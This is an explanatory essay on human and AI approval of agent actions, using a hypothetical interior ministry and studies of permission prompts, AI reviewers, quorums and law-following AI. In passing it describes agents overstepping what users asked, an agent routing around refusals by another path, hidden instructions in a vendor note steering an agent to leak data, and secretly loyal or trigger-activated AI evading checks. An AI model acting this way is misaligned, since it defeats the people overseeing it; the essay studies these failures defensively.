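# Batch Approvals and Standing Authorizations for AI Actions

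## What an approval covers and why high volume makes it coarser

Many institutions require more than one person to agree to an important act. A bank may want two signatures on a large payment, and in many countries the police need a judge's approval before they search a house. These rules catch mistakes and give someone other than the person in charge the power to say no.

AI agents put these rules under strain. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing records, moving money or running programs. Agents can propose actions far faster than people can read them, so the people who must sign tend to sign long lists or approve whole kinds of action in advance. Every required signature is then in place, but perhaps nobody has looked at the action that causes harm.

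### The terms

An *approval* is a decision, by someone who could have refused, that an action may go ahead. For example, suppose a charity has three trustees, and its bank pays out money only when two of them agree. A trustee who signs off a £4,000 payment to a roofer is giving an approval. The *quorum* is the number of approvers who must agree before the action may proceed, which here is two.

Under *per-action approval*, the approvers decide on each action separately before anyone carries it out. The trustees consider the roofer's invoice and the plumber's invoice one at a time. In a *batch approval*, they make one decision about a list of actions already proposed, as when the treasurer brings forty invoices to a meeting and two trustees sign the list. A *standing authorization* is permission for future actions of a described kind. The trustees might let the treasurer pay any electricity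 bill under £500 until the end of the year.

Batches and standing authorizations both save time, but they require different kinds of trust. Given enough time, a trustee can read all forty invoices in a batch before approving them. A standing authorization for electricity bills covers bills that don't exist yet, so the trustee can only judge a description of them and hope that the actual bills fit the authorization's purpose as well as its wording.

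*Approval granularity* is how much one approval covers, from a single action to a whole category over an open period. The roofer's invoice is an example of the finest granularity, because signing it approves one payment. Signing the electricity rule is a much coarser approval, because it covers however many bills arrive by December.

AI products span this range. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how people control agents, finds that programming tools such as Claude Code and Cursor request approval for each command by default. Some other designs request it once per plan. IsolateGPT, a research system, bundles related actions into one decision to reduce prompts while keeping each action visible. At the coarse end, a Claude Code user can choose "always allow", and Copilot CLI offers permissions that last a whole session, so one grant at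 the start replaces many later decisions.

A designer can set a different approval granularity for each kind of action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. By default, an agent has a limited standing authorization to read logs and change files inside the user's own project without asking. The user must approve each change outside the project and each job submission. The system also has an "autopilot" setting, under which the agent never asks for approval, but its developers have not yet moved any class of action to it.

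### Several approvers as a check on power

For the charity, a second signature mostly guards against error and theft. In a government, it also limits the leader's power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, explains why that limit could fail.

Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to apply the force, civil servants have to run the policies, and a workforce has to keep the economy going. Any of these people may refuse an order they think illegal, carry it out slowly, or tell a journalist, so a leader who wants to break the rules must win the cooperation of many others. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson adds that this need forces would-be autocrats to find justifications that supporters can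 rally behind. If AI systems can do the soldiers' and officials' work and obey one person, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone.

The report gives several reasons why a state might build AI systems that obey one person. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so can ask with some legitimacy for machines that follow the commander's orders. It is hard to specify what an AI system should do when two authorities disagree about the law. And in a war or an emergency, officials may rush systems into use with little scrutiny. A coup would not require the whole army to be automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out. Davidson suggests in the interview that a tenth of the systems might be enough if the rest default to doing nothing in a crisis.

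Replacing officials with AI agents removes people who could refuse an order, even if the agents are less capable than the AI in the coup scenarios, which outperforms top human experts. The report treats the whole risk as depending on systems much more capable than those of April 2025, but an official who used to process passport cancellations cannot refuse one once an ordinary agent has taken over the job. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes a similar point about the near term. It cites South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, when several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse.

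What should replace the lost refusals? For military AI, the 2025 report proposes that no single person should control enough systems to stage a coup, and it sketches two ways to arrange this. One keeps the ordinary chain of command, with junior officers each in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can move a large force only by going through human subordinates. The other lets a large group of weapons act together but requires several people to approve its orders before they take effect. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. This second arrangement is a quorum, and one that grows with the stakes. (The report also has a passage on distributing decision-making authority, but that deals mostly with who controls the development of AI: independent boards, contracts that give both companies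 and governments a veto, agreements between countries.)

The three authors say that they are quite unsure which specific rules would work best, and that a determined leader might remove many of the safeguards. They also warn that overcautious rules reduce productivity, which makes them harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. They worry about AI with a secret loyalty as well as AI that openly obeys one person. A quorum is little help against a secretly loyal AI, which could act without proposing anything to the approvers. For that danger, they recommend audits of the models and several independent suppliers.

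The AI system could also do some of the refusing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's model Claude should behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. This safeguard seems worth having, but it works only when the model recognizes the power grab, and a government that dislikes the refusals can look for another model. Human approvers provide a check that does not depend on the model's judgment.

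Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked Davidson whether AI that always upholds the law might make states too rigid. The United States, for example, exists because some colonies broke British law. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of law-following might lock in too much. This worry applies less to a human quorum, whose members can still look at a strange case and decide it on its merits, but only if the case reaches them in a form they have time to read.

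### An interior ministry with 10,000 proposals a day

In a hypothetical interior ministry, AI agents do much of the routine work. They renew residence permits, correct records, pay suppliers, answer police requests for data, and cancel passports. They propose 10,000 actions a day, and by law each one needs the agreement of two of three approvers, who do not owe their posts to the minister, before it can go ahead. Nearly all the proposals are dull, but occasionally an agent proposes to cancel an opposition politician's passport or put a journalist on a watch list.

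Suppose an approver needs two minutes to read a proposal and decide. One approver would then need about 333 hours to review a day's 10,000 proposals, and all three would need a total of 1,000 person-hours. If a person can do perhaps six hours of such work a day before losing concentration, the ministry would need about 167 approvers, rather than its current three, for full review.

Three approvers are still far too few under easier assumptions. If only two people read each proposal, the minimum for the quorum, the work needs about 111 people. If three people read each proposal but take one minute instead of two, it needs more than 80. At two minutes for a careful reading, each of the three actual approvers can read 180 proposals in a day, less than 2% of the 10,000. Reading all of them in six hours would leave each approver about two seconds per proposal.

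Although these numbers are invented, the shortage is real. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports on an October meeting of US officials. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said there that after staff cuts the government no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges, work on networks that the department monitors continuously, and report back afterward. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, still favored keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child.

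### What the ministry can do about it

The ministry could limit its agents to proposing 180 actions a day and still approve each one individually. But it would give up 98% of what its agents could do, which would hurt everyone waiting for a permit. The limit would also not last long, because the more burdensome a safeguard is, the easier it is for someone to argue it away, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note.

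It could hire reviewers, about 56 for each approver's seat. That would cost money and also change who holds the power to refuse. Someone has to appoint and promote the 167 people, and if the minister does it, their approval is no longer a check, even though they still sign. Each reviewer would also see only 180 of the day's actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. A request for a list of home addresses looks harmless to a reviewer who does not know that a colleague has just approved a request for the names of people at a demonstration. Even reviewing every action separately can therefore miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, and dividing the work among more people makes this problem worse.

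The approvers could sign batches instead of single actions. All three independent people would still see every action beforehand, but they would no longer consider each one individually. A hundred batches of a hundred actions leave each approver between three and four minutes per batch, which is the same two seconds per action as before. Batching saves effort only if the items are so alike that judging a few of them is as good as judging them all. Ninety-nine cancellations of expired passports may well be that similar, but the hundredth item, the politician's passport, may look just like them on the list.

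It could ask the approvers to *grant standing authority*, for instance to renew any permit whose holder has no criminal record. This frees nearly all of their time, but they no longer see the actions before they happen, so control depends on how well the description of permitted actions separates good ones from bad ones. That is difficult even on a small scale. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which people wrote rules for an AI agent, three of the categories covered by the rules contained both actions the agent needed for its work and actions that overstepped it. A rule of "allow" for such a category could let the unwanted actions through, and a rule of "never" could block the useful ones. Permission at the start is also a poor substitute for control later on. European law requires that people be able to oversee,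 intervene in and interrupt a high-risk AI system, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen before the work begins does not enable them to do this.

Or the ministry could *let an AI reviewer decide*. An AI reviewer is a model that checks another AI system's proposed actions and allows, blocks or escalates them. It can read all 10,000 requests and pass a few dozen to the humans. Its value depends on its catch rate, the share of harmful requests that it refuses. But even if the catch rate is excellent, the ministry gives up the chance for a human to refuse any action that the reviewer allows by itself, and the quorum was there to protect that chance. Whoever writes the reviewer's instructions also decides what the approvers see. If that person works for the minister, the ministry again has AI that answers to one leader, this time through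 the reviewer's instructions.

### Why institutions delegate anyway

None of this makes delegation suspect in itself. Ministers do not sign every passport, and nurses give certain medicines under a doctor's written instructions without phoning the doctor. Institutions delegate for good reasons, which designers of approval systems should take seriously.

One argument is speed. If a traveler reports a stolen passport an hour before a flight, the ministry has to block it within the hour, and an approval the next morning comes too late. Delays can also add up for a whole state. The later Forethought article, whose proposals for autonomous weapons include having several parties approve orders, admits that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy is of little use if the democracy loses out to foreign rivals. But speed is a weaker argument for many of the actions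 that matter most. Taking a passport away for good, unlike blocking it for a day, is hardly ever urgent.

Another reason to delegate is local knowledge. A clerk in a fishing town knows that half the crews share three surnames, so a watch-list match is usually a false alarm, while an approver in the capital sees only a one-line summary. The gap may be wider with AI agents, since the agent can read the entire file and the approver has two minutes. If the aim is to avoid honest mistakes, this is a strong case for leaving the decision with whoever knows the most. The case is weaker if the worry is abuse of power, because approvers are then useful for their independence from the minister, which doesn't require them to know as much as the clerk.

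The reason most relevant to the ministry is that attention is scarce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, finds that per-action oversight is already under strain in the industry, and cites Microsoft's argument to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. It also describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* agrees that prompts stay meaningful if designers reserve them for *consequential actions*, meaning actions whose harm would be grave or hard to reverse, or would shift who holds power.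 Too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically, while too few may mean that the question comes after the irreversible step. The paper regards the right balance as an unsolved research problem.

Such a division would help the ministry a great deal. Suppose that 100 of the day's 10,000 actions are consequential. Three approvers working six hours a day can each spend more than three and a half minutes on every one of those 100, nearly twice what the original calculation allowed, without the ministry hiring anyone. The other 9,900 would go ahead in batches, under standing authorizations or after review by an AI. This works only if someone has picked the right 100. If the politician's passport is among the 9,900, the approvers can do their own work faultlessly and never see it.

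## How well people and AI reviewers catch a dangerous request

Batches, standing authorizations and AI reviewers all replace per-action approval, so evaluating them requires knowing how well per-action approval works. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it works badly when requests are frequent and danger is rare, but a good deal better when the approver can see what an action will do.

### One dangerous command per person

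The largest test comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI reviewer checks the agent's actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

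A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. They worked in a purpose-built environment where the agent asked permission for its commands as usual. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The AI reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

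The AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. It follows that both refused 137 commands and both allowed 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the AI stopped alone. A person clicking through prompts adds almost nothing as a second check, at least for dangers this obvious.

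Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Even so, the decline is worrying for the interior ministry, where an approver who spends two minutes on each proposal reaches the fiftieth in less than two hours.

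The 13.6% may be too low for people in general, because the testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder had been wiped. Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and those who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

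### What users do when nobody is testing them

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this alone doesn't show carelessness, because nearly all commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. How users avoid the prompts is more informative. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

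These are very broad standing authorizations, which people grant mainly to avoid interruptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a program called "setup" looks routine whatever the program contains.

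Programmers describe their own habits only slightly more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. Another said they would read nothing if a deadline were three hours away.

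In the survey, three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If people do this, they should be more likely to notice a dangerous command than a safe one. But these are self-reports from volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they are hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate. Perhaps people overrate their own care, or perhaps they read the command but don't understand what it would do.

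Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A system that learned what its user wants from past clicks would treat approvals given out of fatigue as lasting preferences. For the ministry, this means that an approver's record of agreeing to 5,000 data requests is poor evidence that the 5,001st should go through without an approver.

### When people write the rules in advance

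People who tire of prompts might do better by deciding once, calmly, before the work starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, a trip and the tidying up afterward. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven overreached, going beyond anything the user had requested. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was traveling, and reading private messages.

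One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and passed ten to the person. The third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The group that decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points), or about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

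The rules people chose explain this result. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions back to people as prompts, and people approved 133 of those, or two-thirds. The group without rules approved 40% of the same seven actions. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, so people had approved nearly all of the overreaching actions that ran.

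People may have been more lenient after writing rules partly because of selection. Someone who objects to an assistant reading private messages may write "never" and so not see the prompt, which leaves the more relaxed participants to answer it. But selection can't fully explain the difference. In the rules group, 31 of 35 people still saw the prompt about posting their travels publicly, and 15 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 43%, compared with 21% in the group without rules. Having written a rule may also have made people feel protected. Yan cannot say which explanation is right, but participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

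Participants who had answered "never" to an example of an overreaching action still approved that action in 24 of the 56 cases where it later appeared as a prompt. For private-information requests, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", even though every such request that day was overreach and "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate ones.

The experiment covered one scripted day, involved no real money, and used only four crude categories. People might have committed themselves more often with finer ones. Still, officials drafting standing rules will also be tempted to avoid committing themselves, and may write "refer to the approvers" beside every awkward case. This postpones the decision until the approvers have the least time to make it, even though it looks cautious.

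### What the approver can see

In other experiments, people caught far more than 13.6%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a test in which 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on harmful requests. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the action's exact details approved 43%. A third group also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. The last group had the same facts as the third, plus a sentence or two stating the combined effect, for example that an attachment contains the raw invoice rows that the user had said not to send. This group approved 24%.

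Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last group, which saw the information better arranged, did better than the third, but that difference could be due to chance.

| Experiment | What the person saw | Harmful share of requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shell commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Short description of the action | Half | 45% |
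| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Action, history and combined effect | Half | 76% |
| Yan, per-action group | Plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 60% |

These experiments tested different kinds of danger, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But in the two with the higher rates, people read plain language, and about one in every two or three requests was harmful. In a working approval system, the approver may see one harmful request in thousands. That is closer to the top row than to the others, so a designer should be cautious about assuming a catch rate of 60% or 76%.

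People took a median of 33 seconds to decide when shown the combined effect, compared with 16 seconds when shown the short description. At 33 seconds each, one approver would need about 92 hours to review one day of the ministry's 10,000 proposals. People also rejected more of the harmless requests when shown the combined effect, 14% rather than 8%.

### Judging a plan instead of a command

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This might mean that people think harder about plans, which is plausible because a plan arrives once, before anyone has become impatient, and shows the purpose of the work in ordinary language. For example, detaining one man over an expired visa looks routine on its own, but not as one step in a plan to check the visas of everyone who attended a certain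 demonstration.

But people often reject a plan just to change it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that some products let users attach comments or changes when they review a plan. A programmer might send one back to request a different library or to have the tests written first, neither of which concerns danger. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than rejecting a command, which interrupts half-done work. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 39% were about safety, and its experiment planted no dangerous plans. The 39% is therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but it is little evidence of whether they would catch a harmful step. Testing that would require hiding such a step in a plan and counting how many people find it.

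A plan also describes only what the agent expects to do. In the invoice example, the user asked for summary totals to go to an auditor, and any sensible plan would have included that step. The agent added the raw rows later, after reading hidden instructions in a vendor's note. Approving the plan could not have prevented this, and neither could a bare approval prompt at the end, since the file name and recipient were both fine.

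A refusal, like an approval, can apply to a single step or to the outcome it serves. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the programmer could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. In the ministry, an agent whose proposal to cancel a passport fails might propose a border alert instead, which would also keep the person in the country. An approver needs a way to refuse the outcome as well as the step, and this is easier to do when reviewing a plan. So the ministry probably wants one review of the plan's purpose and another of the actual effect just before anything irreversible happens.

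### From programmers to officials

None of the people in these studies was deciding whether to detain someone. The closest large record of officials at work concerns search warrants. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed more than 33,000 applications that Utah police filed over three years through a timestamped electronic system. Judges approved 93% at the first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds.

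Utah's judiciary disputes this. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026) that the researchers had left known errors in the data uncorrected, and that by its own figures judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The two numbers may conflict less than they seem to, because a few very long reviews can pull the average up to 12 minutes even if half of all reviews take three minutes or less.

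Like the 97% for Claude Code, the 98% approval rate doesn't measure how many bad requests reviewers catch. Police who expect a judge to read their applications may write better ones and drop the hopeless ones, so a judge who seldom refuses can still do some good. De Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants. Most seemed justified, but several had little support. One was for DNA swabs from two people in a car where officers had found a stolen gun, and it included no facts to explain why anyone needed the DNA.

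Some of the judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a friendlier judge came on shift. Former prosecutors took about two minutes longer than other judges and approved less often, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps people who have seen warrants fail in court know where to look for problems. If so, training in how harmful requests are disguised might help the ministry's approvers more than telling them to concentrate.

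The evidence on decisions about force comes from simulations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in ambiguous images, with advice from a robot. When the robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, seems to conflict with this result. Its participants often doubted that a computer understood morality, and none of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly.

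These results are compatible because the first comes from what people did when they were unsure of a fact, and the second from what they wrote about a moral dilemma. An approver might think little of an AI's moral judgment and still accept its report that the man in the picture is carrying a rifle. So it seems wise for approvers to record their own view of the facts before they see an AI reviewer's.

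Fatigue and dependence on what the screen shows probably affect officials as well as coders and consumers, and the Utah record gives no reason to think that holding office prevents either. The exact percentages can't be assumed to carry over. Officials have a legal duty and sign their names, which should help. But they lose nothing personally when they approve a bad detention, whereas a programmer who approves a bad command may lose their own files. Also, no one in the coding study had made the dangerous command look routine on purpose, as a minister with something to hide might. The ministry therefore can't rely on a catch rate from any of these studies and will have to measure its own with seeded tests.

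### Whether an AI reviewer can replace an approver

An AI reviewer doesn't tire, and it did far better than people on the planted commands, but it did less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer's design. Simple actions such as reading files go ahead unchecked. A fast filter that leans toward blocking checks every other action, and any action it flags gets a second, slower check. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic has since strengthened the system with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, and the share of that firm's synthetic attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

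The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the planted commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. One worry is that a malicious third-party software package could tell the agent to run a second, innocent-sounding package that steals data. The command would look ordinary because the harmful code is inside the second package.

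In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer's reliance on the user's consent matters a great deal for the ministry, because auto mode protects users from their agents, while the quorum is there to protect everyone else from the user. If the minister types a clear order to cancel a critic's passport, a reviewer of this kind has all the consent it needs. The figures on real sessions also leave out harm that the user explicitly requested. Some rules, such as the one against sending secrets to outsiders, apply even when the user wants to break them, but the user can leave auto mode and an administrator can disable it.

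Even a reviewer independent of the minister only checks whether an action breaks a rule, while an approver can also refuse an action that breaks none. Suppose the law lets the minister cancel any passport "in the national interest". Cancelling a critic's passport is then legal on its face, but an approver may still refuse because this is the third critic targeted in a month. An AI reviewer could be useful here, since it reads all 10,000 proposals and might notice the three critics before any human does.

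### Filter, escalator or vote

The ministry can limit an AI reviewer to acting as a *filter*, which may refuse an action but never approve one. Everything it lets through still goes to the human quorum, so the approvers keep all their power but save little time. They might also check less carefully because they assume the filter has dealt with anything bad. An agent can reword a refused request and try again. If each rewording of a harmful request had an independent 11% chance of getting through, six attempts would give the agent about a 50% chance of success. Rewordings aren't really independent, but the risk is a good reason to limit them. Anthropic stops the agent and calls in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The approvers should also see what the filter blocks, because a minister who controls its rules could use the filter to hold up payments to the election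 commission.

As an *escalator*, the reviewer allows most actions itself and sends the rest to people. This is the role that saves approvers time. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the full system wrongly stopped 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the ministry would get about 40 false alarms a day. The fast filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5%, which would mean 850 false alarms a day and take each approver 28 hours at two minutes per alarm.

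Escalation is wasted, however, if people approve the flagged requests anyway. The model in Yan's second group escalated all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved 46% of them. The group blocked 54%, no better than the people who had no help. The planted-command experiment suggests the result could be worse. If the AI reviewer had handed its 937 refusals back to the same testers, and they had judged them as they did before, 800 of the commands would have run and the final catch rate would have been 13%. Real escalation should do better, provided flagged requests look different from the rest. Yan's participants saw the same neutral description in all three designs. A flagged request could instead open with the reason for concern and the likely effect, and fail unless the quorum acts.

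The third option is to let the AI reviewer vote as one of the three approvers. The AI and one human can then supply the two approvals required, and whoever controls the model's instructions controls one vote. Giving the model two votes would be worse, since both copies would tend to make the same mistake. This option seems to offer no advantage over using the AI as a filter, except that fewer humans have to agree.

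For the ministry's 100 or so consequential actions a day, the AI reviewer should filter requests before a full human quorum reviews them. For the other 9,900, where a miss does less damage, it can decide which requests to escalate to people. Anthropic similarly still recommends that users of its own product review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Law-following AI

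An AI reviewer that checks a leader needs a standard that the leader didn't write, and the law is an obvious candidate. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law, even for the person or body they act for. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that the proposal rests on the ordinary law of agency, under which people who act for others must still obey the law themselves.

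The case for it starts from why human officials refuse illegal orders. They can go to prison, and sometimes their victims can sue them. Neither threat deters an AI agent, so a henchman would obey the law only to keep its principal out of trouble. Victims may also lose their legal remedies. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner the medicine that protects his sight, and the prisoner goes blind. He can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same, he may have no claim against anyone, because there is no "person" to sue under the relevant statute, the medical staff acted in good faith, and the state may be immune.

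Older proposals of this kind required someone to translate the law into code. Current models can read statutes and reason about them directly, which makes the idea more practical. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes starting with the state's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration. It suggests that Congress require agencies, as a condition of funding, to show by a specified test that their AI agents follow the law before deploying them.

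O'Keefe and colleagues doubt it would be wise to keep AI agents out of such work altogether, though they take no firm position. Their reasons are that the public would lose the benefits, rival states might not hold back, and governments may need trusted AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

The proposal itself has harder problems. An agent cannot follow every law to the letter, so someone has to choose a core set, probably from constitutional and criminal law, and decide what the agent should do when the law is unclear. An agent might also behave well only when observed, or stop following the law when given a secret phrase. If agents are meant to check one leader, the most important open question is whose reading of the law they follow. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the US president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch,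 and they think there are good arguments that it would not. If the courts disagreed, the agents might have to accept the president's reading, which would let the president set the legal standard they apply.

Law-following agents would still help the ministry meaningfully. They would refuse plainly illegal orders before an approver saw them, leaving approvers more time for proposals that are legal but suspicious. They would not help much against false facts. In the prison example, even a pharmacy agent that followed the law perfectly would withhold the medicine if it received the forged note, unless somebody thought to call the doctor.

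## How a harmful action passes while the quorum stays intact

The interior ministry's records may show two valid signatures on every action, including the harmful ones. The approvers may have signed without looking closely (*inattention*) or accepted a harmful action because it came with others they wanted (*bundling*). The harm may come from a series of permitted steps (*composition*) or from a large action that someone split into pieces too small to need approval (*splitting*). An official may also claim that an old permission for something else covers the harmful action (*stretching*). A stricter quorum helps only with inattention, and it may help less than calculated.

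### Inattention

In the planted-command experiment that Willison discussed, people approved 86.4% of the dangerous requests. Suppose each of the ministry's three approvers misses harmful requests at that rate, independently of the others, and an agent proposes to put a journalist on a watch list.

All three approve with probability 0.864³, or 64.5%. Exactly two approve with probability 3 × 0.864² × 0.136, or 30.5%, with the factor of 3 because any of the three could be the one who refuses. A two-of-three quorum passes the request in either case, for a total of 95.0%. A single approver would pass it 86.4% of the time, so adding two colleagues has made the ministry less safe. Requiring all three to agree would pass it 64.5% of the time.

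The two-of-three rule does badly because a refusal has no effect unless a second approver also refuses, and careless approvers rarely refuse the same request. This is the reverse of the Condorcet jury theorem, a classic result about when majorities can be trusted. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions, including that voters are right more often than wrong and judge independently. If approvers caught 60% of harmful requests, a two-of-three quorum would pass 35% of them, compared with 40% for one approver. If they catch less than half, the quorum passes more harmful requests than one approver would. Before choosing the rule, a designer should therefore find out whether approvers catch more than half of harmful requests.

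Unanimity blocks more harmless requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 3% of them, again independently, a unanimous rule stops almost 9%, or nearly 900 of the ministry's 10,000 proposals a day. The two-of-three rule stops fewer than 30. Unanimity also lets one absent or obstinate approver halt everything, which seems tolerable for cancelling passports but not for renewing permits.

The approvers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. All three read the same one-line summary, perhaps at the end of the same long afternoon, and two may follow the third, who is more senior. If the summary omits a fact, all three lack it, and adding more approvers who see the same summary does not supply it. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which describes an online approval game, concedes that players could not properly judge several of the game's prompts. For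 example, reading a certain settings file is harmless for one programmer but exposes passwords for another who keeps them there.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model this by giving each reviewer's judgment a shared part and a private part. More reviewers can average out the private errors but not the shared ones. Their correlation figure runs from 0, where nothing is shared, toward 1, where everyone judges alike. Putting the 86.4% miss rate into their formula gives these shares of harmful requests passed:

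| Rule | Independent approvers | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Two of three | 95.0% | 89% | 86.4% |
| All three | 64.5% | 73% | 86.4% |

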